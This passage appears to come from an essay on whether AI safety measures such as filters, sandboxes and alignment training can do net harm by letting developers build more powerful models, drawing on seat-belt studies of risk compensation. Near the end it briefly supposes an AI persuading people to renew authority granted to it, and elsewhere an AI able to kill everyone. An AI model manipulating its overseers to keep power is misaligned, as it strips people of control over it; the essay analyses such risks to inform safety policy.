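Rapid growth in damage makes this condition much harder to meet. If damage doubles every year and a measure postpones the failure by five years, the damage grows 32-fold. The measure then has to reduce the chance of failure to about 3 percent. But damage may reach a limit. A climber who is already high enough to die from a fall loses nothing by going higher, and once an AI could kill everyone, delaying the failure adds no deaths. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, though they suggest that an AI might do even worse things than that.

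Whether to adopt a measure also depends on how likely it is to only postpone failure. In the example, suppose the measure either reduces the chance of failure to 0.6 or leaves it at 1, and damage rises from 10 to 15 in both cases. The measure then reduces expected damage only if the chance that it merely postpones failure is below one in six. Someone who thinks the chance is lower than that should adopt the measure, but still can't call it "never worse than nothing", because it does harm if it only postpones failure.

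### Risk compensation

The older idea of risk compensation is less extreme, since the extra risks that protected people take may cancel only some of the benefit. If this offset is 50 percent of the protection, the measure still helps, and at 100 percent it achieves nothing. The climbing argument holds only if the offset is above 100 percent, where the measure does harm.

Economists have studied this most closely in cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other safety features, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* explains. Engineering studies implied that yearly road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) and a related article, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had responded by taking more risks. He found that the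 rules had saved some people inside cars but that more pedestrians had died, so total deaths had not fallen. Even this famous result is an offset of roughly 100 percent, which means the rules did not increase total deaths either.

Later studies found much smaller offsets. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and linked the federal standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths. Regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the devices' direct benefit was far larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little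 or no offset.

The "FALSE" stamps that Pennycook and colleagues tested allow a similar calculation for false security. Across all the false headlines, people's greater willingness to share the unstamped ones cancelled about 16 percent of the stamps' benefit. In the Michigan insulation trial, any comparable offset from families turning up the heat was too small to detect.

According to ModelThinkers' *Peltzman Effect*, the inventor Bill Booth proposed a rule that skydivers take more chances as their equipment gets safer, which keeps the death rate constant. Many now fly faster parachutes and attempt difficult manoeuvres close to the ground. Yet skydiving has become steadily safer over several decades, so the extra risk-taking can't have fully offset the safety gains.

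These results make an offset above 100 percent look unusual, but they are only a rough guide to AI. A driver wearing a seat belt may go a little faster but can't make the car a hundred times as powerful, while an AI developer with a good safeguard might increase the power of its systems by close to that much over several years.

### How to look for it among AI developers

Release decisions would provide some of the best evidence. Before testing a new filter, a company could write down which model it would release, when, and to whom if the filter failed the test. If the filter passed, outsiders could compare the actual release with that plan to see how much extra exposure the filter had allowed. To judge whether the filter did net harm, they would also need to estimate how much it reduced the risk per user, because greater exposure alone shows only compensation.

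A developer could give a random half of its testing teams a stronger sandbox, then count how often each half gave agents wider permissions or ran them without a monitor. If the teams with the stronger sandbox took more risks, that would be evidence of compensation. The experiment would help settle whether trust in a sandbox makes testers careless, a question that OpenAI's July incident left open.

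Comparing developers would also help. If safeguards are what allow AI to become more powerful, companies with weak safeguards would be expected to slow down or stop after accidents. If they continue at the same speed, competition is probably driving them, and withholding safety measures would only make their systems more dangerous. Researchers would have to account for differences in money and chips, which also affect a company's speed.

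### Which measures are chalk

The argument counts mainly against measures that let developers go on to build more powerful models. Alignment training is an obvious example. Sterri and Skjelbred note that training models on human feedback arguably made them reliable enough to succeed commercially, which helped pay for more powerful ones. The argument also counts against misuse filters and isolated tests when a good result leads to a wider release. All these measures are still worthwhile if they reduce the chance of failure enough to outweigh the added damage.

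The climbing argument partly reverses the earlier accounting. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* points out that developers are more likely to skip a safety technique if it greatly reduces performance. They are therefore more likely to adopt a filter that barely affects performance, but such a filter also does less to slow the climb. A long delay for testing makes a developer much less competitive, but someone who accepts the climbing argument would count part of that loss as a benefit, provided that rivals slow down too.

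The argument mostly doesn't apply to measures that limit the damage after a failure, such as respirators and backups that an attacker can't reach. These measures reduce D₁ directly, and few developers are likely to build a more powerful model because hospitals have better masks. The exception is a government or company that uses such defences to justify releasing something riskier. The argument also doesn't apply to pauses and recalls, because pauses stop AI from becoming more powerful and recalls take a dangerous model out of use.

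Most of the measures this argument spares work better against force than against persuasion. It is easy to imagine a safety net for a cyberattack or a virus, but much harder to imagine one for a government that has willingly handed its decisions to an AI. Every grant of authority to an AI could expire after a year unless people renewed it. That would limit the damage from a bad grant, as long as the AI could not persuade people to renew it.
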